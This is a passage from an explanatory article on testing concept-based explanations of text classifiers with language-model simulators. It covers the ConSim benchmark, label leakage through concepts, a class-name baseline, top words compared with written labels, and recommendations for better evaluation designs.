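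Very different concepts could produce the same score. In an experiment with dentists, physicians and surgeons, the sparse autoencoder and SVD both scored 0.712. The autoencoder's main concept for "dentist" included "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while SVD's main concept was about professors and scholarship, and counted against that class.

When the simulator was given the class names, sparse autoencoders led the other five methods by only 0.013 to 0.018, and Semi-NMF's differences from PCA and SVD were not statistically significant. These results don't show that Semi-NMF's concepts are better than PCA's for predicting a classifier in this setting.

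### Concepts that give the label away

Hiding the class names stops the simulator from answering directly, but it creates a different shortcut. One of the *ConSim* prompts describes an NMF concept by the words "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth". If the prompt also lists this concept as important for Class_8, the simulator can work out that Class_8 means dentists and classify the biographies itself, as before.

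To measure how much this helps, Poché and colleagues added a baseline that uses the class names as concepts. For a biography that the classifier labels "surgeon", the explanation is the concept "surgeon", which contains no information about how the classifier works. When the class names were hidden, the baseline scored higher than every real method, including the sparse autoencoder by 0.022, and it scored 0.138 higher than no explanation. When the names were visible, it scored 0.002 higher than no explanation, a difference that was not significant.

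The sparse autoencoder's gain over no explanation was therefore about 0.116, less than the gain from revealing the names alone. Revealing the names may not account for all of the autoencoder's gain, but the experiment can't show that anything else contributed. The same doubt applies to NMF's first place in *ConSim*. NMF may have beaten PCA because its concepts matched single professions more closely and so revealed the labels more clearly. That closer match would still help someone name the concepts, but it wouldn't show that the concepts help anyone predict the classifier's mistakes.

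The same *ConSim* prompt contains a more informative concept, whose top words are "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india", and which counts in favour of "dentist". The classifier may have learned to associate Indian names and places with dentists. Someone who knew this could predict that the classifier might mistake a physician in Delhi for a dentist, which the label alone would not suggest. A good test should reward a method for finding this concept, but finding it may barely raise an average score over ordinary biographies.

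### Top words compared with written names

Both studies also compared ways of describing a concept. *ConSim* compared the top five words with labels from OpenAI's o1 model, which proposed the labels and sample sentences for each. Every concept then received the label whose sentences activated it most. The top words ranked higher overall, and on IMDB the o1 labels ranked below no explanation. This is a poor test of written names, though, because o1 never saw the concepts' own examples, and a concept that none of o1's labels fitted still received the closest one.

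The replication directly tested names that a language model wrote for the concepts. The top words scored significantly higher than these names in five of the six prompt types that include concepts, and there was no significant difference in the sixth. Label leakage can't fully explain this, because the top words also did better in all three prompt types with visible class names.

So it makes sense to show the top words even when a written name is available. They take little computation to produce, and a reader can see when they don't fit together. But the result applies to language models as readers. People may find a short phrase easier to remember than five words, and neither study tested this.

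### Designing a better test

Poché and colleagues make several recommendations for future tests with language models:

- Use more texts that the classifier gets wrong. If it is wrong on 80% of them, a simulator that only solves the task scores about 20%, which leaves much more room for explanations to help.
- Include a baseline that reveals the class names, and don't credit a method for gains that this baseline can match.
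- Use several simulators, report each one separately and give more weight to the better models.
- Run enough random selections of texts, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks. The clearest gains came from emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance.

Their simulators had no more than 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first. Larger models might make better use of explanations, or they might be even better at solving the task themselves.

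The husky experiment suggests a way to run the missing test for COCKATIEL. One could train a film-review classifier on data in which an irrelevant detail, such as a mention of the cinema, nearly always appears with a negative label. Three groups of people would then learn to predict the classifier, one from COCKATIEL's concepts, one from reviews sorted by class score, and one from unsorted reviews with only the classifier's predictions. In many of the test reviews, the detail and the real sentiment would suggest opposite labels. Understanding these reviews and knowing the class names would not be enough to predict the classifier, so if the COCKATIEL group did better than the others, that would be good evidence that the concepts had revealed the classifier's reliance on the detail.
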